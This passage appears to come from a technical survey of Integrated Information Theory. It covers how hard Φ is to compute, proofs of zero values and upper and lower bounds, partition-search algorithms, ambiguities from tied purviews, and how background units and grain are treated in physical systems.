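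Still, there are reasons to doubt that a fast exact method for Φ will turn up. Mayeux notes that a system's value is not built up from the values of its parts, that it can jump after a small change in wiring, and that the nested searches interact and so can't be handled separately. Because of these properties, the standard techniques for simplifying such problems don't work. This doesn't prove that a fast exact method is impossible, and for particular families of networks mathematicians can avoid the search altogether.

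### The search over grains

All the counts so far are for a single grain, but IIT requires a search over grains as well. The 2018 version of PyPhi skips this search, on the assumption that the user has supplied the grain with the highest Φ. A published value is therefore the system's Φ only if that assumption holds.

Even toy systems have a large number of grains. Ten units can be grouped into larger units in 115,974 ways, not counting the choice to leave them all separate. A group of five binary units has 32 joint states, which can be divided into "on" and "off" states for the group in about 4.3 billion ways. Larger units may also update over several of the original time steps. Marshall and colleagues explain that a larger unit must meet modified versions of IIT's requirements, which eliminates some options, but the analyst has to test the options to find out which.

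Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, describe the possibilities for real physical systems as infinite and know of no convincing shortcut. Although they criticize the measure, they don't treat this difficulty as an objection to its existence. They write that a physical system may "instantiate its own maximisation" even if no outside observer can compute it.

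A maximum doesn't seem to depend on anyone searching for it, although Aaronson joked that nature would have to solve an NP-hard problem to decide whether to make a system conscious. Chess likewise has a definite result under perfect play, even though nobody knows what it is and no computer can examine all the games.

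## Results proved without exhaustive computation

A proof can establish facts about integrated information in systems far too large to analyse by search. The easiest values to prove are zeros.

### Systems with a value of zero

A system is *strongly connected* if a chain of connections leads from every unit to every other unit. If it isn't, some one-way cut severs no connections, so φ_s for the whole system is 0. To find such a cut, take a unit X that has no chain leading to some unit Y, and put X in one part with every unit it can reach. No connection runs from that part to the rest, because X could reach any unit that such a connection led to, and that unit would already be in X's part.

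This argument depends only on the wiring diagram, not on the units' rules, noise or current state. It applies to every purely feed-forward system and to every set of two or more units within one. Single units score 0 because they don't affect themselves. A feed-forward system therefore contains no complex of any size.

When a system has some feedback, its parts can have positive φ_s even if the whole has φ_s = 0. Tanabe compares two networks of three units that each copy correctly 75 per cent of the time. In one, the units form a ring, and φ_s is 0.494. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. The pair and the third unit are not connected, so the whole has φ_s = 0, but the pair alone has 0.658, more than the ring. The third unit alone has about 0.415, by the formula for a self-copying unit. According to the theory, the ring is therefore one conscious entity and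 the other network contains two, even though both networks have the same probabilities for the next state when all three units are on.

In this family, the whole system often has φ_s = 0. If each of n units copies exactly one unit and is copied by exactly one, only 1/n of the possible wirings form a single ring. The rest have φ_s = 0 for the whole system, which is nine in ten wirings when there are ten units.

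The result also narrows the search for complexes, because any complex of two or more units must be strongly connected. An analyst can therefore divide a network into its strongly connected pieces and search only within them. In a ring, leaving out any unit breaks the only loop, so every smaller set has a φ_s of 0. A ring of any size is therefore a complex whenever its own φ_s is positive.

But strong connectivity doesn't guarantee a positive value. The deterministic copy pair is strongly connected, yet its φ_s is 0 under the revised definition. Whether the theorem holds also depends on the measure, since a one-way pair had a value of 1 bit under IIT 2.0. Of the fifteen measures Tegmark compared, only four, including the IIT 3.0 measure, are always zero for one-way systems whichever direction the signals run. Seven can be positive in either direction.

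### Upper bounds

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, prove how large the IIT 4.0 quantities can be. They start from the fact that noising one binary input can at most halve the probability of an outcome. The noised probability is an average over the input's two possible values, one of which is the real value, so it is at least half the original probability. Halving a probability causes a loss of at most 1 ibit, so the loss from a partition, in ibits, is at most the number of possible connections it severs. This bound justifies dividing each partition's loss by that number when looking for the minimum partition.

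Several ceilings follow for a system of n binary units:

| Quantity | Ceiling (ibits) | Copy pair's ceiling | Copy pair's value (2023 definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism of m units over a purview of p units | m × p | 1 for one unit over one unit | 1 |
| φ_s | n(n − 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum over all distinctions | ½n² × 2ⁿ | 8 | 2 |

The last ceiling grows much faster than the amount of information a system can store. Ten binary units can store at most 10 bits, but the ceiling for the sum over their distinctions is 51,200 ibits. The sum can be this large because it includes a separate term for every overlapping set of units.

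Relations can add far more. The value of a relation depends on how many units its distinctions share and on the weakest distinction involved, where the strength of each is its φ_d divided by the number of units in its cause and effect. Suppose that k distinctions all concern the same unit in the same state, and each has strength r. Every selection of two or more of them is a relation, and the shared unit contributes r to each. Its total contribution is

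r × (2ᵏ − 1 − k)

Suppose several distinctions concern the same unit, and each relation among them adds r to the sum of relations. Two distinctions then add r, ten add 1,013r, and a hundred add about 10³⁰r. In a ring of three or more units, where each copies its neighbour, only two distinctions concern any given unit, so the relations add only a fixed amount per unit. But in other systems of n units, all 2ⁿ − 1 possible distinctions could concern the same unit. The upper bound on the sum of relations therefore grows in proportion to n² × 2^(2ⁿ), which is more than 10^315,000 for twenty units.

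The formula also suggests which systems might have a large Φ. Since the weakest member limits a relation, the sum of relations for a given total strength of distinctions is largest when the distinctions are equally strong. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi argue that random wiring makes distinctions too uneven, whereas a grid with the same pattern of connections throughout can keep them similar. Large purviews also help because more distinctions overlap. Purview size can matter more than the strength of the distinctions, so a structure with a higher sum of distinctions may have a lower sum of relations.

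No system of more than one unit can have all its mechanisms reach their ceilings at once. A mechanism reaches its ceiling only if it makes the state of its purview certain and none of its parts could do so alone. Suppose unit C turns on only when A and B are both on. If both are on, they make C's next state certain, but A alone leaves the probability that C turns on at one half, so A can't reach its ceiling over C. If A alone made C's state certain, B would add nothing, and the pair would fall short of its ceiling instead. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that this conflict arises whenever one mechanism contains another and their purviews overlap. Mechanisms that merely share some units can also restrict one another.

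To see how much these conflicts matter, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi built networks of four to eight units in which every set of a chosen size determines its own next state with certainty. Because the networks are so symmetrical, the minimum partition for a set of K units must be one of only K/2 + 1 candidates. The sums over distinctions grew roughly as 2ⁿ, without the extra factor of n², and came close to a numerical ceiling that they calculated for this kind of system. They think the same ceiling may hold for all systems but haven't proved it.

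Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show that their upper bounds remain relevant if relative entropy replaces IIT 4.0's intrinsic difference. The bounds also apply to any set of units, whether or not it is a complex. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that densely connected grids in the back of the cerebral cortex have an enormous Φ. The bounds allow this, but an upper bound can't show that any system has a large value, because it may be far above what real systems reach.

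### A lower bound for a growing family

Mayeux proves that the networks in his infinite family have a large Φ as well as being complexes. He arranges N binary units in a circle. At each tick, every unit reads its own state and the states of its next two neighbours clockwise, and it turns on if an odd number of the three are on. This rule is called *exclusive-or*, or XOR. No unit reads more than three units, however large the circle is.

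Under the XOR rule, the loss from a partition depends only on how many units it damages. A unit is damaged if the partition noises one or more of its inputs, and each value of its next state then has probability ½. The next state of an undamaged unit is still certain. If a partition damages d units, the probability of the specified state therefore falls from 1 to (½)ᵈ, a loss of exactly d ibits.

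This covers effects. For causes, Mayeux assumes that N isn't divisible by 3, which ensures that each state of the circle has exactly one possible predecessor. The loss on the cause side then equals the loss on the effect side. When N = 3, by contrast, all three units read the same three inputs and so agree at the next step, with half of the eight states leading to 000 and half to 111.

He then has to show that the whole circle has a higher φ_s than any part of it. Because partitions compete on loss per possible connection severed, one that damages more units can still be the minimum if it severs many more connections. Applied to a circle of eight units, his bounds give the following comparison:

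| Units damaged | Possible connections severed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at most 16 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at most 26 | at least 0.115 |
| 4, by a particular cut into arcs of 2, 3 and 3 units | 36 | 0.111 |

The cut into three arcs has a lower loss per connection than any cut that damages fewer than four units. The minimum partition must therefore damage at least four, so φ_s is at least 4. Mayeux proves the corresponding inequalities for every N of 8 or more. Any partition tied for the minimum must also damage at least four units, so this lower bound on φ_s doesn't depend on how one breaks ties.

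For the parts, he uses the gap left by a missing unit. He takes a run of units that ends at the gap and contains about half of the candidate's units, and replaces all input to the run from the rest of the candidate with noise. Units in the run mostly take input from each other. The last unit takes input from the missing unit, but that unit is now part of the background, so the partition cannot cut this connection. The partition disrupts at most one unit, even though it severs about a quarter of the m² pairings in a candidate of m units. The loss per connection is so low that, even if the minimum partition severed every possible connection, φ_s could not exceed 4m/(m + 1), which is always below 4. For seven units, the bound is 3.5.

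The whole circle therefore has a φ_s of at least 4, while every part has less than 4, so the circle is a complex. This result holds in every state. Mayeux's theorem states that the whole has more than 4, but his proof establishes only "at least 4".

His bound on Φ applies only when all the units are on, a state that the circle never leaves. In this state, every run of at least three neighbouring units is a distinction. Three in a row settle the next state of the first one, because it reads exactly those three, but two in a row settle nothing. Many runs pass through any given unit, so the formula for relations applies. Mayeux shows that at least N²/8 runs share a unit and that each has a strength of at least 2⁻ᴺ/(2N), which gives

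Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2⁻ᴺ/(2N) − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With twenty units, fifty distinctions sharing a unit form about 10¹⁵ relations. Even though each may be worth only 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ ibits, Φ is at least 2.68 × 10⁷. With forty units, it is at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶.

These figures are far from tight. The proof identifies 81 runs through a unit when N = 20, and using that number instead of 50 would raise the bound to about 5.8 × 10¹⁶. For eleven or fewer units, the published formula gives a negative number, so the bound is uninformative. The bound holds for any selection among tied purviews, because the distinctions it uses are present under every choice.

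The family's Φ is also far below the general ceiling. Mayeux originally expected it to grow doubly exponentially in N, as the ceiling does. But he found that the only distinctions appear to be runs of neighbouring units and the whole circle. By his formula, a circle of twenty units has 341 distinctions, out of more than a million possible mechanisms. He checked the formula exhaustively for circles of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units and sketched an argument for other sizes, but his formal proof doesn't include the formula.

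Mayeux verified both main theorems in Lean, a program that rejects any formal proof with an invalid step. Language-model assistants wrote the formal proofs from statements he had fixed in advance, but this is not a reason to distrust the reasoning, because Lean checked every step. Lean does not check whether the formal definitions match those of IIT 4.0. Mayeux wrote these definitions himself, in a separate library of about 7,300 lines, and a mistake in them would mean the theorems are about a different quantity. His comparisons with PyPhi on small systems reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. The paper is a preprint, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared.

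The theorems also cover only one very regular family of networks. They show that a large Φ doesn't require dense wiring, but they give no lower bound for a brain or an arbitrary network. The circles are deterministic, so their φ_s is 0 under the revised definition. Adding noise might restore a positive value, but the proof wouldn't apply, because it relies on the next state of every undamaged unit being certain.

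### Faster searches for the minimum partition

The fast search for submodular measures works on any system. In *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017), Hidaka and Oizumi prove that it applies when the loss from a division is the mutual information between the two parts, which is how much knowing one part's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. They use an algorithm that Maurice Queyranne published in 1998.

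Queyranne's algorithm orders the units by starting with any one and repeatedly adding the unit that fits best, according to a fixed formula, with those already chosen. If the last two units are t and u, submodularity guarantees that putting u alone on one side gives a loss no higher than that of any other division that separates t from u. The best division therefore either isolates u or keeps t and u together. The algorithm records the division that isolates u as a candidate, merges t and u into one unit, and repeats. For n units, this produces n − 1 candidates, and the best of them is the best division overall.

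Each of the n − 1 rounds takes a number of evaluations proportional to n², so the total grows as n³. Hidaka and Oizumi confirmed that the answers matched those of an exhaustive search for systems of up to 16 units. For 40 units, their program took about a second, whereas they estimated that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. For 1,000 units, the program took about 2 hours and 42 minutes. They also extended the method to divisions into k parts, but the number of steps then grows as n^(3(k−1)), which is already n⁶ for three parts.

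*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* tests the same algorithm on two measures that are not submodular, so it is not guaranteed to find the right division. *Stochastic interaction* compares how well the whole and the separate parts predict the next state, while *geometric integrated information* is meant to isolate the influences that pass between the parts over time. The researchers ran the algorithm on random 14-unit networks and compared its answers with those from exhaustive searches. It always found the right division for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it did so in every network with unstructured wiring and in 97 per cent of those made of two separate blocks.

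In the few failures, the value was close to the true minimum, but the division was badly wrong. It separated one unit from the rest, when the correct cut ran between the two blocks. An algorithm can therefore give a good estimate of how integrated a system is without finding where it divides most easily.

For larger systems, the researchers could check the algorithm only against a second search method, which uses random sampling. The two methods agreed on every simulated network tested, with 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for geometric integrated information. For stochastic interaction, they also agreed on recordings from 64 electrode channels on a monkey's brain. This agreement is good evidence that both methods found the minimum but doesn't prove it, and the researchers recommend repeating the checks on each new kind of data.

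None of this provides a fast way to calculate φ_s or Φ in IIT 4.0. Queyranne's algorithm requires the loss from a division not to depend on the order of its two parts, but IIT 4.0 allows one-way cuts, and the two directions can have different losses. IIT 4.0 also divides each loss by the number of possible connections severed. This kind of adjustment can destroy submodularity, as the one used in IIT 2.0 does even for mutual information.

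Even with a fast partition search, the rest of the procedure would remain, and the researchers could not express the search for the complex as a submodular problem. Even for mutual information, the algorithm may miss some of the divisions that tie for the minimum, but this is harmless because tied divisions all have the same loss. In IIT 4.0, partitions can tie on loss per connection and still differ in total loss, as those of the copy pair do.

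## Ties that give one system many values

In IIT 3.0, ties among a mechanism's partitions do not affect Φ, because later steps use only the size of the loss, which is the same for tied partitions. However, when several purviews tie for a mechanism's largest φ (small phi, the mechanism's own integrated information), any of them satisfies the definition, and each has its own probability distribution. Φ depends on those distributions through the earth mover's distance between collections of concepts, so two analysts who both follow the definition can get different values of Φ.

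### One pair of gates, many values

Hanson and Walker demonstrate this with two units, A and B, each of which takes input from itself and the other. A is an AND gate, which is on only if both units were on at the previous tick. B is an OR gate, which is on if at least one was. Both units are now off.

Because A is off, the previous state was 00, 01 or 10, each with probability ⅓. A was therefore off in the previous state with probability ⅔, compared with ½ without that information. Moving the difference of 1/6 in probability a distance of 1 gives φ = 1/6. B's past gives the same result, and so does the past of both units together, measured across its weakest split. On the effect side, the same three purviews tie at ¼. The φ of A's concept is the smaller of its cause and effect values, so it is 1/6 for all nine combinations of cause and effect purviews.

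The distributions differ, though. The table compares two of the nine combinations, listing the probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. The distances are from the null concept.

| Purview for cause and effect | Cause distribution | Distance | Effect distribution | Distance | φ × total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 1/3 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 5/36 |
| A alone | ⅓, ⅓, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6 | ¼, ¾, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 5/72 |

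Destroying A's concept would cost twice as much under one choice as under the other. Hanson and Walker call both results Φ, but the pair's Φ depends on what a cut does to both concepts, and neither one-way cut destroys either of them. B's concept also has nine equally good versions, so the intact pair has 81 possible structures. Three of them show how far Φ can vary if the analyst keeps the same choices after each cut wherever possible:

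| Purviews chosen for both concepts | Cost of cutting A to B | Cost of cutting B to A | Φ (the smaller cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gate's own past and future | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The past and future of both gates | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The other gate's past and future | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If A's concept concerns only A and B's concerns only B, cutting the connections between them changes neither concept, and Φ is 0. If each concept concerns the other gate, the same cuts change both concepts, and PyPhi reports a Φ of 0.09.

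Hanson and Walker modified PyPhi to follow every tied option and found 83 possible values for this pair, including 0. Their procedure may count too many values, because it combines the results for the two cuts without requiring both to use the same intact structure. Adding that requirement could only shorten the list. All three values in the table meet the requirement, so the pair can still come out as either integrated or not.

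### Ten published systems

Among the ten systems in Hanson and Walker's survey, the copy pair has no such ties because each of its units takes input from only one unit, so no other purview can tie. The other nine systems each had multiple integrated information values, often dozens or hundreds.

The three-unit network from the cell cycle of fission yeast had 244 values, ranging from 0 to 0.83 bits. Marshall and colleagues had published a value of 0.09 for it in 2017 and treated its integration as a sign of biological importance, an interpretation that would be hard to keep if the value were 0. The AND+OR pair and a network of four noisy AND gates also had both zero and positive values. The noisy network shows that noise doesn't remove ties when it affects interchangeable units equally.

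The ranges are wide for systems this small. Hanson and Walker calculated the values for all 256 deterministic two-unit rules and found none above 1.5 bits, yet a typical range in their survey covers about half a bit.

They conclude that researchers chose the published values arbitrarily. This is too strong for most of the sample, because PyPhi follows a stated rule of selecting the largest of the tied purviews. Under that rule, all ten systems have a single positive value. The important questions are whether the rule is justified and whether it always works.

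### Four proposed repairs

Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, argues that a mechanism can't have several causes because the exclusion axiom requires each experience to be definite. Each cause contributes something to the experience, so a mechanism with two equally good causes might put both red and blue in the same part of someone's visual field. The argument assumes that two causes can't jointly produce one quality, such as purple. Moon defends this assumption by saying that IIT allows information to be integrated only among mechanisms, not within one.

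Oizumi and colleagues chose the largest purview because it provides information about more units for the same φ. Moon objects that IIT's postulates don't require this preference. The rule also fails when tied purviews are the same size. Tononi had acknowledged in a 2012 footnote that only one of them is realised at a time but "which one is indeterminate". In such cases PyPhi takes the first purview it encounters, so the answer can depend on the order in which the program lists them. This weakness is hard to see in Hanson and Walker's ten systems because most of their gates have two inputs, and the largest purview is then usually the single set containing both. When they tested three majority gates that each read all three units, the rule still left a range of values.

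Krohn and Ostwald (2017), in *Computing integrated information*, preferred the smallest purview, on the principle that one shouldn't multiply causes beyond necessity. In the AND+OR pair, this rule removes the purview containing both units but leaves A and B tied, so Φ could still be 0 or 0.18. In one of Krohn and Ostwald's own examples, the rule eliminated only one of three candidates. They added a preference for the candidate that contributes most to the structure in cases without ties, but admitted that it doesn't generalise.

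They also proposed a different measure, the difference between the total φ of all the concepts before and after a cut. Tied purviews have equal φ, so this measure has a single value. But for the AND+OR pair, the total is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 both before and after either cut, so the difference is 0. The measure also leaves out the shapes of the distributions, which IIT 3.0 identifies with the quality of experience.

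Moon's own solution is to reject all the tied purviews. Suppose a mechanism has two equally irreducible causes. Removing either one doesn't change the mechanism's φ, because the other remains. Neither cause makes a difference, and in IIT what makes no difference doesn't exist. Moon would therefore discard both and take the next most irreducible purview, repeating this for any further ties until only one purview has the highest remaining score.

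Hanson and Walker leave out this last step and treat the mechanism as having no purview. This doesn't change the result for the AND+OR pair, because all three possible purviews tie and none remains, so both concepts disappear and Φ is 0. The step could matter in larger systems, so their other results for this rule may not apply to what Moon proposed.

They reject both the summing measure and Moon's rule for giving 0 to a system they consider clearly integrated, since cutting an input to an AND gate affects what the gate can do. Their objection relies on an intuition that conflicts with IIT 4.0. When A is off, it stays off whatever B does, so cutting the connection from B leaves the specified state just as probable, and φ_s is 0. A more serious objection to Moon's rule is that removing one cause makes a difference if the other is also absent. If two people hold up a table that either could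 support alone, it would be wrong to conclude that neither is doing anything.

### Do ties multiply as systems grow?

Hanson and Walker argue that ties must become more common in larger systems. They use the pigeonhole principle, which implies that some purviews must share a φ value if there are more purviews than possible values. (They state this condition backwards, but their calculation uses it correctly.) For a system with n states, they count n! purviews and at most n⁴ values of φ, and the ratio n!/n⁴ grows without limit as n increases.

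Both counts are wrong. A system of u binary units has n = 2ᵘ states and 2ᵘ − 1 purviews, so the number of purviews is n − 1, not n!. The figure of n⁴ comes from assuming that assigning n equal portions of probability to n states gives at most n² distributions, but four portions and four states give 35 distributions, not 16. The probabilities also aren't always multiples of 1/n, even in deterministic systems. The AND+OR pair has four states, but A's cause distribution contains thirds.

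The conclusion doesn't follow from the corrected counts. If probabilities did come in portions of 1/n, every earth mover's distance would be a multiple of 1/n between 0 and u, which allows u × n + 1 values. Ten units would then have 1,023 purviews and up to 10,241 possible distances, so the pigeonhole principle wouldn't force any ties.

The narrower claim that symmetry produces ties at any size still holds. If a gate treats ten inputs alike, all 252 sets of five inputs have the same φ as a cause, and they all tie if the best purview contains five inputs. Hanson and Walker suspect that symmetry also causes the ties in their sample. Biological neurons have connections of different strengths, so an exact tie between two of their purviews would usually be a coincidence.

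Breaking the symmetry makes the value unique but can also make it sensitive to tiny changes in the system. Suppose both gates in the AND+OR pair give the wrong output one time in a million when only A was on. Each gate's best purview is then its own past and future, and Φ is close to 0. If the same rare error occurs when only B was on instead, each gate's best purview is the other gate's past and future, and Φ is close to 0.18. An experimenter could not easily tell the two pairs apart, but IIT 3.0 gives them very different values.

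### The rules in IIT 4.0

Hanson and Walker held that choosing among tied values would require an additional postulate. Albantakis and colleagues rely on their principle of maximal existence. In an appendix on ties, and in remarks elsewhere in the paper, they give a rule for each stage:

| What ties | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cause or effect states of a candidate system | Take the state with the higher φ_s; if that also ties, take the one that gives the higher Φ |
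| Partitions of a system | Take the one with the larger loss before normalisation |
| States of a single purview | Take the state that agrees with the cause or effect state of the whole system |
| Purviews of a mechanism | Take the one that gives the higher Φ |
| Overlapping systems | Reject the tied systems and take the next best one that is unique |

Moon had briefly mentioned that one could choose among tied purviews by taking the one that makes the final value largest, or the one that makes it smallest. Albantakis and colleagues take the one that makes it largest. They expect this will usually favour purviews that support more relations, and therefore larger purviews.

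The new measure removes some ties but not those due to symmetry. For an AND gate that is off, the past of either input alone scores ⅔ × log₂(4/3), or 0.28 ibits. The past of both inputs together scores at most half that, because the probability is spread over three states. The three-way tie of IIT 3.0 becomes a two-way tie between purviews of equal size, so preferring larger or smaller purviews could not resolve it.

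The choice can also affect the total far more than it did in IIT 3.0, because IIT 4.0 adds up relations. Suppose a complex contains twenty AND gates that all read the same two units, X and Y, and the gates are all off and equally strong as distinctions. If every gate's cause is "X was off", the causes overlap at X in 1,048,555 relations, compared with only 2,026 relations if ten gates have X as their cause and ten have Y. The rule selects an arrangement in which all the gates have the same cause, so this part of Φ is about 500 times as large as under an even split.

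The rule therefore produces a definite number, but a different rule would produce a very different one. Someone could justify reporting the smallest total by citing IIT's principle of minimal existence, which says that nothing exists more than the least it exists. Albantakis and colleagues could reply that a purview determines what a mechanism's cause is, and that the minimal principle only limits how irreducible it is. But they don't keep the two principles separate, because they use the minimal principle to find the weakest partition and then the maximal one to choose among partitions that tie for weakest.

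Mayeux also takes the largest total, and makes the choice explicit with a *selector*, a function that picks one tied cause and effect for each mechanism. A finite system has finitely many selectors, so a highest value always exists, but finding it may require a further search. Twenty gates with two options each give about a million selectors.

Several selectors can also reach the same maximum. In the example, the causes could all concern X or all concern Y. Albantakis and colleagues argue that structures still tied at this point would generally be identical from the system's own perspective and differ only for an outside observer. That is plausible if exchanging X and Y leaves the whole system unchanged, because the two structures then have the same form. But Albantakis and colleagues don't prove it for all ties, and two structures of different forms could have the same total by coincidence.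 IIT would then determine the quantity of consciousness but not its quality, which the theory identifies with the structure.

Ties between overlapping systems leave a larger gap. Suppose units A, B and C have a φ_s of 0.6 as a set, the pairs AB and BC each have 1, and no single unit has more than 0.2. Under the rule in the table, the two pairs drop out, much as tied purviews do in Moon's proposal, and the set of three becomes the complex. But Mayeux's definition requires a complex to have a higher φ_s than every system that overlaps it, including those eliminated by a tie. Neither the set of three nor any other candidate meets this condition. Albantakis and colleagues call the same condition sufficient for being a complex, without calling it necessary, so their rule doesn't contradict it. The three units therefore contain one conscious entity on one reading of IIT 4.0 and none on the other.

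## Transition probabilities, background conditions and grain in physical systems

Ties cause problems even when the analyst has a complete description of the system. The units, states, time step and TPM were given for the copy pair and the other small networks. But to apply the theory to a physical system such as brain tissue or silicon, the analyst must specify each of these and decide how to treat everything outside the candidate system.

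The transition probability matrix (TPM) matters most. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, the journal version of a 2024 preprint, explain that IIT treats a physical system as being its TPM, not just as being described by it, with no need to suppose underlying properties such as mass or charge. The TPM therefore has to cover the smallest units that anyone could observe and manipulate. The units' next states must also be statistically independent of one another, given the present state.

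Testing for independence is partly a way to detect missing units. Suppose two units copy the same coin, which the analyst has overlooked. They always agree, although neither affects the other, so their next states are not independent. Including the coin as a third unit restores independence. A time step that is too long can also break independence, because one unit may then affect another within a single step.

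Nobody has a complete transition probability matrix (TPM) for a brain or a chip. Marshall and colleagues concede that in practice their principles can only guide the search for likely complexes, and only with many assumptions and approximations. They also treat the TPM as constant for convenience, though they expect a real system's TPM to change at every update.

### Units outside the candidate

Consider three units, A, B and C. A copies C, and C comes on if A and B were both on at the previous tick. The candidate consists of A and C, so B is part of the background. If an experimenter holds B on, C copies A, so the candidate behaves exactly like the copy pair and has a φ_s of 2 ibits under the 2023 definition. If the experimenter holds B off, C stays off whatever A does. The connection from A to C still exists, but noising it changes nothing, so φ_s is 0. Whether A and C form a conscious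 entity therefore depends on B, which isn't part of the candidate.

Albantakis and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, treating outside units as fixed conditions that don't contribute directly to what the system is. Exclusion has a similar feature, since it allows matter outside a system to determine whether the system is conscious. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has objected to this, given that IIT says experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues answer that "intrinsic" needs to mean only that consciousness doesn't depend on an observer's point of view. The same answer would apply to background conditions.

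Computing effects requires only the present state of the background B, but computing causes also involves B's state one tick earlier, which the versions of IIT handle differently. Oizumi and colleagues fix the background units to their actual past and present states. In IIT 4.0, the analyst instead assumes that all past states of the whole universe of units were equally likely, calculates the probability of each past state of the background given the present state of all units, and uses those probabilities to average over the background's past states. This procedure is called *causal marginalisation*.

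Suppose now that a coin toss sets B at every tick, and that at present A and B are on and C is off. Because C is off, A and B can't both have been on one tick ago. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and B was on in only one of them. The analyst therefore treats C as a unit that comes on with probability ⅓ if A was on, and never if A was off. The table applies the 2023 formula for φ_s throughout, so that only the treatment of B's past varies:

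| Treatment of B's past state | Probability that C comes on if A was on | φ_s of A and C (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| IIT 3.0's rule, if B was on | 1 | 2 |
| IIT 3.0's rule, if B was off | 0 | 0 |
| IIT 4.0's rule | ⅓ | 0.16 |

Under the older rule, two systems in the same present state can have different values because a coin landed differently one tick earlier. The newer rule gives both systems the same value, 0.16. A shared value suits a measure of what a system is in its current state, but 0.16 is not the value for either possible history.

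The averaging must also be done separately for each unit in the candidate. If two units both copied an outside unit whose past state is uncertain, averaging for the two together would make them appear correlated, as if they were connected. Averaging for each unit and then multiplying the results removes this correlation. Sometimes the background's state does not affect the result. Using IIT 4.0's rule, Mayeux proves that the XOR circles are complexes for every background state.

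### How IIT chooses the grain

Albantakis and colleagues note that the units in a brain could be anything from whole regions down to quarks, and the time step anything from minutes to microseconds. IIT takes the grain with the highest φ_s, which can be a coarse one. Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, and Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, found this with earlier measures of integrated information. *Intrinsic units* adapts the search for this grain to IIT 4.0 and adds rules about what can count as a unit.

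The smallest units are *micro units*. A *macro unit* is a group of them, together with a number of micro time steps and a rule that maps the group's states over those steps to "on" or "off". Both kinds must have exactly two states. A micro unit with three states would need an internal mechanism to distinguish them, so it wouldn't be the smallest unit. Extra states in a macro unit would let small-scale mechanisms add to the large-scale value, even though no partition at the large scale could cut those mechanisms.

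A macro unit must also have a higher φ_s than any of its parts. In one example, four units stand in a square, and each is much more likely to come on if its horizontal neighbour was on. Without vertical connections, each unit alone has a φ_s of 0.024 and each vertical pair has 0, so a vertical pair can't serve as a macro unit. Adding a vertical connection that raises the probability of coming on by 0.01 gives the pair a φ_s of 0.005, which is still too low. A connection that raises the probability by 0.25 gives the pair a higher φ_s than either member, so the pair qualifies. Without this requirement, an analyst could build a complex out of macro units whose members barely interact. A macro unit doesn't need a higher φ_s than the larger sets that contain it, because exclusion applies to the complex as a whole.

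To avoid counting micro units twice, no micro unit may belong to two macro units, and no background unit may carry the effects of two macro units in the same complex. When signals between two macro units pass through a third, the analyst replaces the signals along that indirect route with noise.

Marshall and colleagues work through three small systems:

| Micro units | Macro units | Highest φ_s with micro units only | φ_s with macro units |
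|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, which is on when both members are on | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 2, each on when both of its members are on | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| 8 | 2, each set by one output unit over two ticks | 0.135 | 1.118 |

In the first system, both units are off. Each is unlikely to be on at the next step unless both are on now, so a unit that is off is hardly affected by the other, and cutting the connections between them makes little difference. Treated as a single unit, however, the pair reliably keeps its state, staying off with probability 0.997 and on with probability 0.90. The coarse description doesn't distinguish among the three joint states that count as "off", but the differences among them have almost no effect on what happens next.

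For the two-unit system, the researchers tried all 14 ways of turning the pair's joint states into "on" and "off". For the larger systems, they tested only groupings that looked promising. A group of four units observed over two ticks has about 10⁷⁷ possible ways to do this. The last two examples therefore show that a coarse grain can beat the finest one, but not which grain is best.

All these values come from the 2023 formula. The revised definition reverses the result for the first system, the AND-like pair that Mayner and colleagues reanalysed. It also reverses the second result. The two macro units have a 0.986 probability of both staying off, which caps their φ_s at 0.020, while that of the best micro pairs remains 0.044. Some other coarse grouping might still exceed 0.044.

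The choice of grain also affects which neural changes would matter to experience. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's units were minicolumns, which are narrow columns of neurons in the cortex, the time step might be about 30 milliseconds. Changes in the timing of individual neurons would then affect experience only if they switched a minicolumn on or off.

### When there may be no value at all

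Barrett and Mediano argued in 2019 that IIT 3.0 doesn't define Φ for physical systems in general. They raised three problems.

The earth mover's distance requires a distance between any two states. For binary units, IIT 3.0 counts the units that differ, but there is no such obvious choice for units with many possible values. Suppose two units are both at 0. The state (3, 4) is 7 away if one adds the differences, 5 away in a straight line and 4 away if only the largest difference counts. The state (6, 0) is 6 away by all three methods. So (3, 4) is farther away than (6, 0) by the first method but nearer by the other two. IIT's axioms don't favour any of these methods. Barrett and Mediano also point out that the earth mover's distance is only one of many ways to compare probability distributions.

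IIT 4.0 removes the first half of this objection. The intrinsic difference compares two probabilities for the same state, so it doesn't depend on a distance between states. This doesn't settle whether the intrinsic difference is the only admissible measure. Barrett and colleagues still say that defenders would need to prove that their procedure is the only one consistent with the axioms.

The second problem is that a voltage with no definite upper and lower limits can't have a uniform distribution. Every one-millivolt range would need the same probability. The total has to be 1, but it would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero.

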